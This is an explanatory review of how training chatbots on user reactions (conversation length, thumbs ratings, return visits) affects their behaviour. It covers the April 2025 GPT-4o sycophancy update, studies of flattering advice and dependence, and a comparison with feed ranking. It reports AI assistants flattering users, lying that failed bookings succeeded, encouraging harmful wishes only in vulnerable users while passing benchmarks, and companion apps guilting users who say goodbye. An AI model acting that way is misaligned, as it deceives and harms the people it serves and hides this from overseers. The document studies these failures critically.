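Of the three chatbots, the one that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest users. The one trained to avoid rejected replies barely lengthened conversations but did about twice as well on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Still, conversation length looks like a poor proxy for retention, and a measure closer to approval looks better.

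The paper's abstract says that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30 per cent. But in the experiment that measured retention, the best chatbot lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent. The paper also has placeholders where some numbers should be, so its details deserve some caution.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long sessions came back less often, and people who came back very often had shorter sessions. These correlations may exist because different kinds of people use a chatbot differently, in which case they don't show what happens if a developer makes sessions longer. Chai's experiment is better evidence on that question because it changed the chatbot for randomly chosen users.

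Training on return visits has some appeal for a developer who wants to serve users, because returning reflects a decision made away from the screen, like the decision to open the app in the model of impulsive and reflective selves. But people can return out of habit as well as satisfaction, and Irvine and colleagues did not examine whether users were better off for coming back. Return visits are also slow to measure and hard to trace to any one reply, so Chai trained on events inside the conversation and checked retention afterwards.

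### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure from using user reactions as the reward occurred in ChatGPT, a far larger product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

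OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much fuller and says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

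An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction 0.5 points above a flattering reply, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the thumbs reward has a tenth of the total weight, the correction wins by 0.35 points. If it has four-tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. The winner changes when the weight passes a third, even though each reward still gives both replies the same scores. If two separate changes each raised the weight from a tenth to a quarter when tested alone, the correction would still win in both tests, but applying both changes could push the weight past a third. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example illustrates the company's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

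Before release, automated evaluations of the update "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the evaluations and the user comparison, despite the testers' unease, and now calls that the wrong decision.

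A live comparison of this kind could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied largely on the same kind of user judgement as the new reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will record an improvement. The testers were the only check the post mentioned that did not depend on users' reactions or on a list of known faults.

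Much of this is OpenAI's own account, and the company described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It did not publish the results of the live comparison, the rate of sycophancy before and after, or a test that removed only the thumbs reward. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward rather than the other changes. OpenAI also said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

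### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. Their account of the update broadly agrees with the company's and adds important details.

Engineers had made many versions and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In live tests, a version known internally as HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

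The daily return figure casts doubt on whether a longer-term measure would have protected users. OpenAI implied that it would when it blamed short-term feedback in its first post. Whether a person returns the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and HH did well on that too, at least over the length of the test. Choosing among finished versions is also a form of optimisation, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, even if retention never enters the training reward.

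HH tended to keep conversations going too long, while Meta's heart-trained model ended them too soon, but both had become more effusive. The feedback signals might explain the difference if hearts cluster at the end of a chat and thumbs do not, but nobody has compared the two signals on the same model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found that the rollback did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Yet Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The backlash against HH came mostly from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Without that backlash, OpenAI might have kept HH, which had done well with ordinary users in tests.

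It is also unclear whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward was new. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be doing this for the first time, after collecting the ratings for years. But the company's first post had said it normally taught models with such signals.

In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. In a later passage, which ziyunli quotes in notes under the same title, people involved in the training describe a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and the developers trained on which one people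 chose. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on tests of science or reasoning, but they did very well with users, so engineers kept using the signals despite warnings from some staff. By this account, users' preferences had already shaped the model before the thumbs reward was added in April.

### Harmful replies for the few who reward them

If an assistant flatters everyone, some users will eventually complain. An assistant could also learn to behave badly only with users who like that behavior, which would be much harder to notice.

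In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for this with simulated users in four settings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the assistant to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

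| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip, with a faulty booking tool | No mention of an error the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | An enjoyable experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
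| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. In these runs all the simulated users rewarded it, which is especially implausible for therapy. So in a further experiment with the therapy setting, as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The assistant learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful wishes in the 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

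A hypothetical example shows why training leads to this solution. Suppose most users approve of sound advice 80 per cent of the time and harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time, but the vulnerable 2 per cent approve of sound advice 20 per cent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time.

| What the assistant does | Approval from most users | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Average approval |
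|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would lower ratings sharply, and the drop would be obvious. Encouraging only the vulnerable group gives the highest average rating, which would look like a 1.4-point improvement on a dashboard.

Williams and colleagues also ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models, but these often showed no difference from the original model. They showed none when only 2 per cent of users had rewarded harm. Such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Training on paid raters' judgements carries less of this risk, because the model normally has no information about the rater who will judge a reply and can only learn what works on raters in general.

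When a second language model removed training conversations it classified as harmful, the assistant often behaved better. In the booking setting, however, it stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to improve the assistant's behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores.

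These results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble people. The researchers chose settings where they expected bad behavior and wrote the instructions that made some users reward it. They usually described the vulnerable users to the assistant as gullible or dependent. Real people don't announce these traits, though the researchers report that the result held without that description. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The effect appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are all small compared with commercial assistants.

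Williams and colleagues cited experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but those experiments are now in serious doubt. Repeating the therapy experiment with real vulnerable users would be unethical. A developer could instead check its own records for the pattern by seeing whether an assistant gives different advice on the same risky plan to users with different histories. It would have to look at small groups rather than averages.

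### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI continued to rely on user reactions. It promised to test future models for sycophancy before releasing them, and in August 2025 it made GPT-5, which was less validating, the new default. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

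In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that the rise in daily users had been a "wow" bump. A gain of that size gives a company a strong reason to try again. Thumbs ratings could also still be useful despite the April episode, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI noted in its second post.

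OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and people who preferred it to the colder GPT-5.2 protested. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, or about 100,000 people by the magazine's estimate. These users were few and had to seek the model out, so their loyalty is weak evidence of what most users want. It does mean that some people knew of the model's reputation for flattery and still valued it, and OpenAI cannot use thumbs ratings or return visits to distinguish them from people whom the model served badly.

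According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model it introduced in May 2026, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. A developer that wanted only longer conversations would have little reason to remove such questions. OpenAI also said that the model made 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This test used users' complaints to select the conversations but measured accuracy, so a model can't improve its score by being more charming.

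## What does a flattering assistant do to its users?

Thumbs-up ratings, hearts and return visits show that many people like an assistant that takes their side, but not whether it does them any good. Researchers need a separate measure for that, such as whether someone is still willing to apologise after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both approval and willingness to apologise in the same people.

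### How often assistants endorse what people do

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with people. On general requests for personal advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their part in a dispute. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of cases. Given 6,560 statements about lying, forging a signature and other harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

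The paper's main finding is that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than people do. This seems to be the average of the three figures, which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The rates also count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a clear side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements. On these numbers, it explicitly endorsed roughly one statement in ten, explicitly rejected about as many, and took no clear side on the rest.

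### Experiments on quarrels

Three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States tested what such endorsement does to people. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. One of the two also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an endorsing or a critical assistant. The table shows by how many points endorsement changed each rating. The top two rows use scales from 1 to 7.

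| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
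| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the endorsing assistant left people about 25 per cent surer that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism. Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

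A warm tone made no difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgements just as much, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect them. Participants often described the endorsing assistant as "objective" or "fair".

Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so they can't separate the harm of endorsement from the benefit of criticism. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In its experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with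 the neutral assistant. This suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical assistant making people think again, although blame is not the same as willingness to apologise.

In the live chat, the assistant heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may really have been in the right. Participants also reported their intentions straight after the chat, and some who intended to apologise may not have done so.

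### Why the ratings matter for training

In the live chat, users rated the endorsing assistant higher than the other on quality, both kinds of trust and intended return visits, so a developer choosing by these ratings would have picked it. None of the ratings would show that a user failed to apologize. Training on them would therefore make endorsement more common. Adding actual return visits as a longer-term signal would have the same effect if people return as they said they would.

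Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made assistants more appeasing. But they did not train a model in their experiments, and their participants rated advice about disputes in which they had a personal stake. Paid raters usually judge replies to other people's questions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a slight average preference for unwarranted agreement in the preference datasets they audited. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to developers who train on reactions from the people who asked the questions.

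Participants in these experiments saw only one kind of assistant, so they might have changed their minds after seeing another. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 500 people, who each had a short conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, in random order and without labels. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective. If users could choose a personality, many would therefore pick the flattering one, though a large minority would pick something else.

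### Three weeks of agreement

The same researchers followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier chats. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58 per cent of the neutral group.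 They became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, and by the end were nearly as likely to seek advice from it as from friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an assistant raises the standard by which people judge one another. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The fall in satisfaction was statistically related to this narrower gap. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the researchers could assign people an assistant but could not control how well understood they felt. In a separate experiment, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic assistant then expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, which gives the idea some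 support.

Several of the feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them, and was no less intellectually humble. General emotional well-being did not differ between users of the three assistants. The effect on satisfaction is small and comes from a measure registered as exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

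*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested a related quality by making an assistant either seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. It reports that the relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a change in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People felt better right after talking to this version, but this improvement faded with repetition. Emotional conversations were associated with relatively worse emotional health by the end of the month, though a single one had no such effect.

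A temporary lift in mood is still a benefit, and someone with nobody else to talk to may value it a great deal. A rating at the end of a conversation would record that lift, but neither trial found that it led to better emotional health.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in general, not flattery in particular. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names, without anyone reading the conversations. They concentrated on spoken conversations and compared a random sample of users with heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day.

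Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs were common in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. An average over all users would therefore have hidden most of the emotional use.

The two organisations also ran a randomised trial. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or any they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

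*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found in its revised analysis that neither the assigned voice nor the conversation type had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, adjusted for how long people used the chatbot and found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent. That adjustment can mislead, because a more engaging voice may itself change how long people talk.

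People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so it might have made people lonelier, or lonelier people might have used the chatbot more. Studies of compulsive scrolling have the same problem unless researchers change how much people use an app, as in the experiment with phone limits. On average, participants in the ChatGPT trial were less lonely by the end of the month but also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without it.

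Results on companion chatbots are also mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts less contact with people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. But among people who kept using a chatbot, neither intensity of use nor reliance on it for companionship significantly predicted later well-being after controlling for earlier well-being. An indirect link through human contact could exist without showing up in that comparison, but it would be small, since earlier well-being was a far better predictor of later well-being.

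### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A chatbot can also try to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said it was leaving after the chatbot's fourth reply. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

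Training for longer conversations, as Chai did, would be expected to produce replies that delay a user's departure, unlike the early goodbyes of Meta's heart-trained assistant. But it's unclear from the replies alone where the tactics came from. A company may have put them in the chatbot's instructions, and on apps with fictional characters, a clingy farewell may be part of a role the user picked. An audit with simulated users also can't show how real people respond. Some might stay longer, and others might get annoyed and delete the app.

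### Reports of delusions and the lawsuits

The most serious reports concern people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026), which argues for assistants that serve long-term well-being, summarises several press accounts. In one, a speculative late-night chat grew over several days into an all-consuming story while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. The user asked for sanity checks, but the assistant continued the story. In others, families described weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and grandiosity. In some cases, spouses or friends called emergency services, and the person was jailed or involuntarily hospitalised.

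Journalists have documented the crises and some of the conversations. Relatives who read the exchanges said that the user had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that the delusion was true. The claim that the assistant caused the crisis is an inference, and in court it is an allegation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 NBC News report on a lawsuit claiming that Character.AI was responsible for a teenager's suicide, and Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 CNN report on a suit over a teenager's suicide involving ChatGPT. A complaint presents one side's case, and even a verdict would settle legal responsibility for one death without showing how often such harm occurs.

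Researchers sometimes overstate the evidence linking sycophantic AI to self-harm. Ibrahim and colleagues write that a single conversation with sycophantic AI "has been shown" to make self-harm more likely in severe cases, but their source is a newspaper article about one teenager, and one case can't show that the risk increased.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because a developing psychosis or manic episode could itself lead someone to stay up all night discussing a grand theory with a chatbot. The assistant's agreement could then worsen the illness without having caused it. Moore and colleagues used chat logs to characterise such spirals in a 2026 paper cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. Logs can show whether and when the assistant endorsed a delusion, but not how the person would have fared with a more sceptical assistant or none. Conversations with an AI can also durably reduce belief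 in conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in a 2024 experiment cited by Cheng and colleagues.

Press reports and lawsuits are no guide to prevalence either, because they focus on the worst outcomes and miss people who suffered quietly or whom an assistant persuaded to see a doctor. The trials are too small to measure it. If one user in 10,000 had such a crisis in a given month, a month-long trial with 1,000 people would include no cases about nine times out of ten. The same rate would produce 40,000 cases among the 400 million people who, according to Phang and colleagues, were using ChatGPT each week in early 2025. Some of those people would have become ill without a chatbot, so even a complete count of users in crisis would not show how many the assistant had harmed.

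## What changes when a system generates content instead of ranking it?

A feed can only show what someone has already posted, but a chatbot that goes along with a delusion writes new sentences. The two usually differ in other ways too. The table compares a typical ranked feed with a typical assistant and gives the kind of support for each difference.

| | Ranked feed | Assistant | Support for the difference |
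|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Items that people made | Any text | Experiments |
| Signal | Mostly passive behaviour | Deliberate comparisons and voluntary reactions | Well documented, but mixed on which makes the better proxy |
| Restraint | Inventory, content policies | KL penalty, written rules, refusals | Mostly argument |
| Speed | Keeps learning from new behaviour | Changes with each release | A few cases |
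| Reach | Through networks and creators | Private conversations with one shared model | Experiments on feeds, mostly argument on assistants |
| Audit | Chronological list | No natural baseline | The studies themselves |

### Options

A flaw in a ranking formula has no effect until someone makes a post that exploits it. Creators often do so eventually, as publishers and political parties did after Facebook gave comments more weight in its ranking, but they have to notice what works and think it worth the effort. An assistant in training produces the candidate replies itself, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common.

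Best-of-N falls between the two because the system writes its own drafts but can return only one of them. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base policy's replies uses a trick that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and all other replies score the same. Best-of-16 returns the trick in about 0.16 per cent of answers. The best policy under a KL penalty with β at 4 multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹², or about 163,000, so the trick appears in 94 per cent of answers. Best-of-N would need about 28,000 drafts per question to match that. Real training can reinforce the trick only if it is sampled at least once, but this would probably happen in a run that samples hundreds of thousands of replies.

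In experiments, models have generated such tricks themselves rather than selecting them from text supplied by people. Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, produced premature goodbyes, and another policy began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line.

Generating content differs from ranking it less in practice than in principle. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *CTRL-Rec* that the first stage of a modern recommender often searches billions of items. Almost any claim will be among them. They also note that re-ranking a small pool may not give users what they ask for. A small pool can also protect users, since a ranker can't promote a harmful post that the earlier stages left out. It is still debatable whether an assistant finds a given flaw in a proxy objective sooner than a crowd of creators would.

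### Signal

Feeds learn mostly from people's casual actions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that this biases feeds towards reactive behaviour. Quick emotional responses are more frequent than considered ones and more consistent between people, so a model can predict them more easily. The paper is theoretical. It draws on other researchers' experiments and does not measure how much of a feed's training data is reactive.

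Raters who compare two replies have at least read both, but Anderson and colleagues argue that raters still judge only the next turn, because they pick the better reply before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

The evidence on whether deliberate judgements make a better proxy is mixed. Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted produced a less angry timeline than Twitter's. But people also made deliberate judgements when they rated an assistant after discussing their own quarrels with it, and they gave higher ratings to the one that endorsed their conduct.

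Whether a system ranks or generates content also doesn't determine which signal it is trained on. Chai trained its chatbots on whether users sent another message, which is much like training a feed on watch time. Recommender platforms also use surveys and controls such as "see less often", though Carroll and colleagues cite research that people rarely use such controls and that the controls often don't work.

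### Restraint

A content policy targets specific faults, such as spam or incitement. The written rules that developers train into assistants work similarly, except that the assistant has to apply them while it writes. A KL penalty is much less specific, because it penalizes every change from the base policy, including improvements.

Feeds don't usually have anything like a KL penalty, and their selection can be very strong. If a feed shows the top 10 of 1,500 candidates, its distribution has a KL divergence of log(1500/10), or about 5.0, from one that picks candidates at random. Best-of-N reaches the same divergence from its base policy at an N of about 400. The comparison is rough, because the 1,500 candidates have already passed an earlier selection. The feed's main protection is that its ranker can only choose among items somebody has already made, so it can't edit a mildly misleading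 post into a very misleading one.

Nobody has shown that either set of restraints is stronger overall, but experiments show that an assistant's restraints can fail. The legal-reasoning model lost accuracy while it was still very close to its base policy, and Meta's model of heart reactions sometimes penalized justified refusals.

### Speed

A feed can respond to new behaviour quickly. The short-video recommender in the sleep-reminder experiment appears to have changed what it served after a campaign of about a week. Lerman describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data changes the algorithm, and the algorithm changes what people see and therefore do. Small early differences can grow with each pass through the loop. An assistant's weights normally stay the same between releases, so the equivalent loop takes much longer.

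A slower loop gives the developer a chance to test each version before release, but a mistake then reaches everyone at about the same time. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, whereas Facebook took about two years to remove a harmful boost from civic and health posts. A sudden change may be easier to notice than a gradual one, but two cases are too few to establish that.

### Reach

One person's choices in a feed affect what other people see. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which participants rated songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the successful songs varied widely between groups that had started out the same. Quality, as judged by a control group, predicted popularity poorly. This simple ranking had no personalisation, so the effect doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm.

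An assistant's reply to one person doesn't appear in anyone else's conversation, so it can't spread in this way unless the user passes it on. But everyone talks to the same model, which adapts to each of them through context such as a stored profile. A fault in the model can therefore affect many people without any of them seeing that others have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose one in 1,000 of them mentions a mistaken belief about their health, and an update makes the model 1 percentage point more likely to agree. About 12,000 more people would have their mistake confirmed that week.

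Anderson and colleagues argue that developers optimise for individual users' satisfaction and, at best, check the effects on society afterwards. This is plausible, and the experiments on quarrels showed that an assistant's advice can affect someone outside the conversation. But those experiments followed individuals, while in some experiments on feeds, participants influenced one another.

### Audit

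Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological list, which is an imperfect but natural baseline. An assistant's reply has no natural baseline, because there is no default reply that the user would otherwise have received.

Researchers have tried several substitute baselines, and the choice affects the result. In the experiments on quarrels, endorsement from an assistant seemed more harmful when compared with criticism than when compared with a neutral response. Human replies are another possible baseline, but strangers on a Reddit forum may be harsher than a good adviser.

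Assistants are easier to audit than recommender systems in one respect. A researcher can send an assistant the same prompt a thousand times and change a single word, but nobody outside the company can rerun a person's past feed.

### One mistaken belief in both systems

Suppose a woman takes tablets for high blood pressure, and her readings have been normal for two months. The tablets are probably the reason, but she concludes that she can stop taking them.

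Her feed has two candidate posts on the subject. In one, a pharmacist explains why people with normal readings should keep taking their tablets. In the other, a man says he threw his tablets away and has never felt better. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the weights are X's from August 2026 (0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply).

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score |
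|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's explanation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Man who threw his tablets away | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The man's post ranks higher because the woman may well reply with her own readings. X also subtracts 234 times the probability that she will report the post from its score, so a probability of about 0.12 per cent would cancel its lead. But people rarely report posts they agree with. If she replies, the recommender is more likely to show her similar stories, and the man has a reason to write another. A policy against false medical claims might not help, because he has only described his own experience.

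Now suppose she asks an assistant whether she can stop, and says she thinks she can. The base policy agrees with her 10 per cent of the time. The next table shows how often the optimised assistant agrees if the reward favours one answer over the other by half a point.

| β | Reward favours correcting her | Reward favours agreeing with her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 23% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 45% |

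Raters who know something about blood pressure would probably favour the reply that corrects her, but users who share her belief might give a thumbs-up to the one that agrees with her. The same training method can therefore make the assistant much safer or much more dangerous, depending on who judges the replies.

An assistant could also be more persuasive than the man's post if it agrees with her, or than the pharmacist's post if it corrects her, because it can use her own readings as evidence. To correct her, it can ask which drug she takes, answer her objections and suggest that she call her doctor before changing anything.

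To audit the feed, a researcher would check whether the man's post also appears in her chronological timeline. To audit the assistant, the researcher could ask it the same question without her opinion. If the answer changes, the assistant was probably deferring to her. An unchanged answer could still be wrong, so the researcher would also need a medical expert to check it.

### Feeds of generated video

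Some products generate content and then rank it. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million by February, according to estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

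OpenAI gave no official reason when it closed Sora. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that Altman got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The headline gives this as the reason OpenAI closed Sora, but the article's summary says the app used too much computing power. Computing demand is the better-supported explanation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* also describes the closure as part of a cull of "side projects" that needed a lot of server capacity, and OpenAI would be less likely to plan a revival if it had turned against addictive feeds.

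Meta's equivalent is Vibes, a feed in the Meta AI app that contains only AI-generated videos. In early 2026 Meta began testing it as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta said it wanted to give people "a more focused and immersive environment" for creating and sharing videos, as quoted in Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. According to Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, Meta said that many users sent their videos directly to friends, but it released no usage figures. Meta did report that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year, but Social Media Today notes that this isn't very informative, because Vibes had existed for only the last few months of that year.

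A person still has to start each video on Vibes, either by writing a prompt or by remixing a clip from the feed. A flaw in the ranking therefore goes unexploited until a creator makes a video that benefits from it, though probably not for long if copying a successful clip takes only seconds. If a company trained the video model itself on watch time, the model could learn to exploit the flaw without a creator discovering it first.

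### Generative recommenders

A generative recommender usually selects existing content rather than creating it, despite its name. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a model that generates the identifier of the next item a user will interact with. It generates this identifier much as a language model generates a word, whereas an ordinary ranker scores each candidate.

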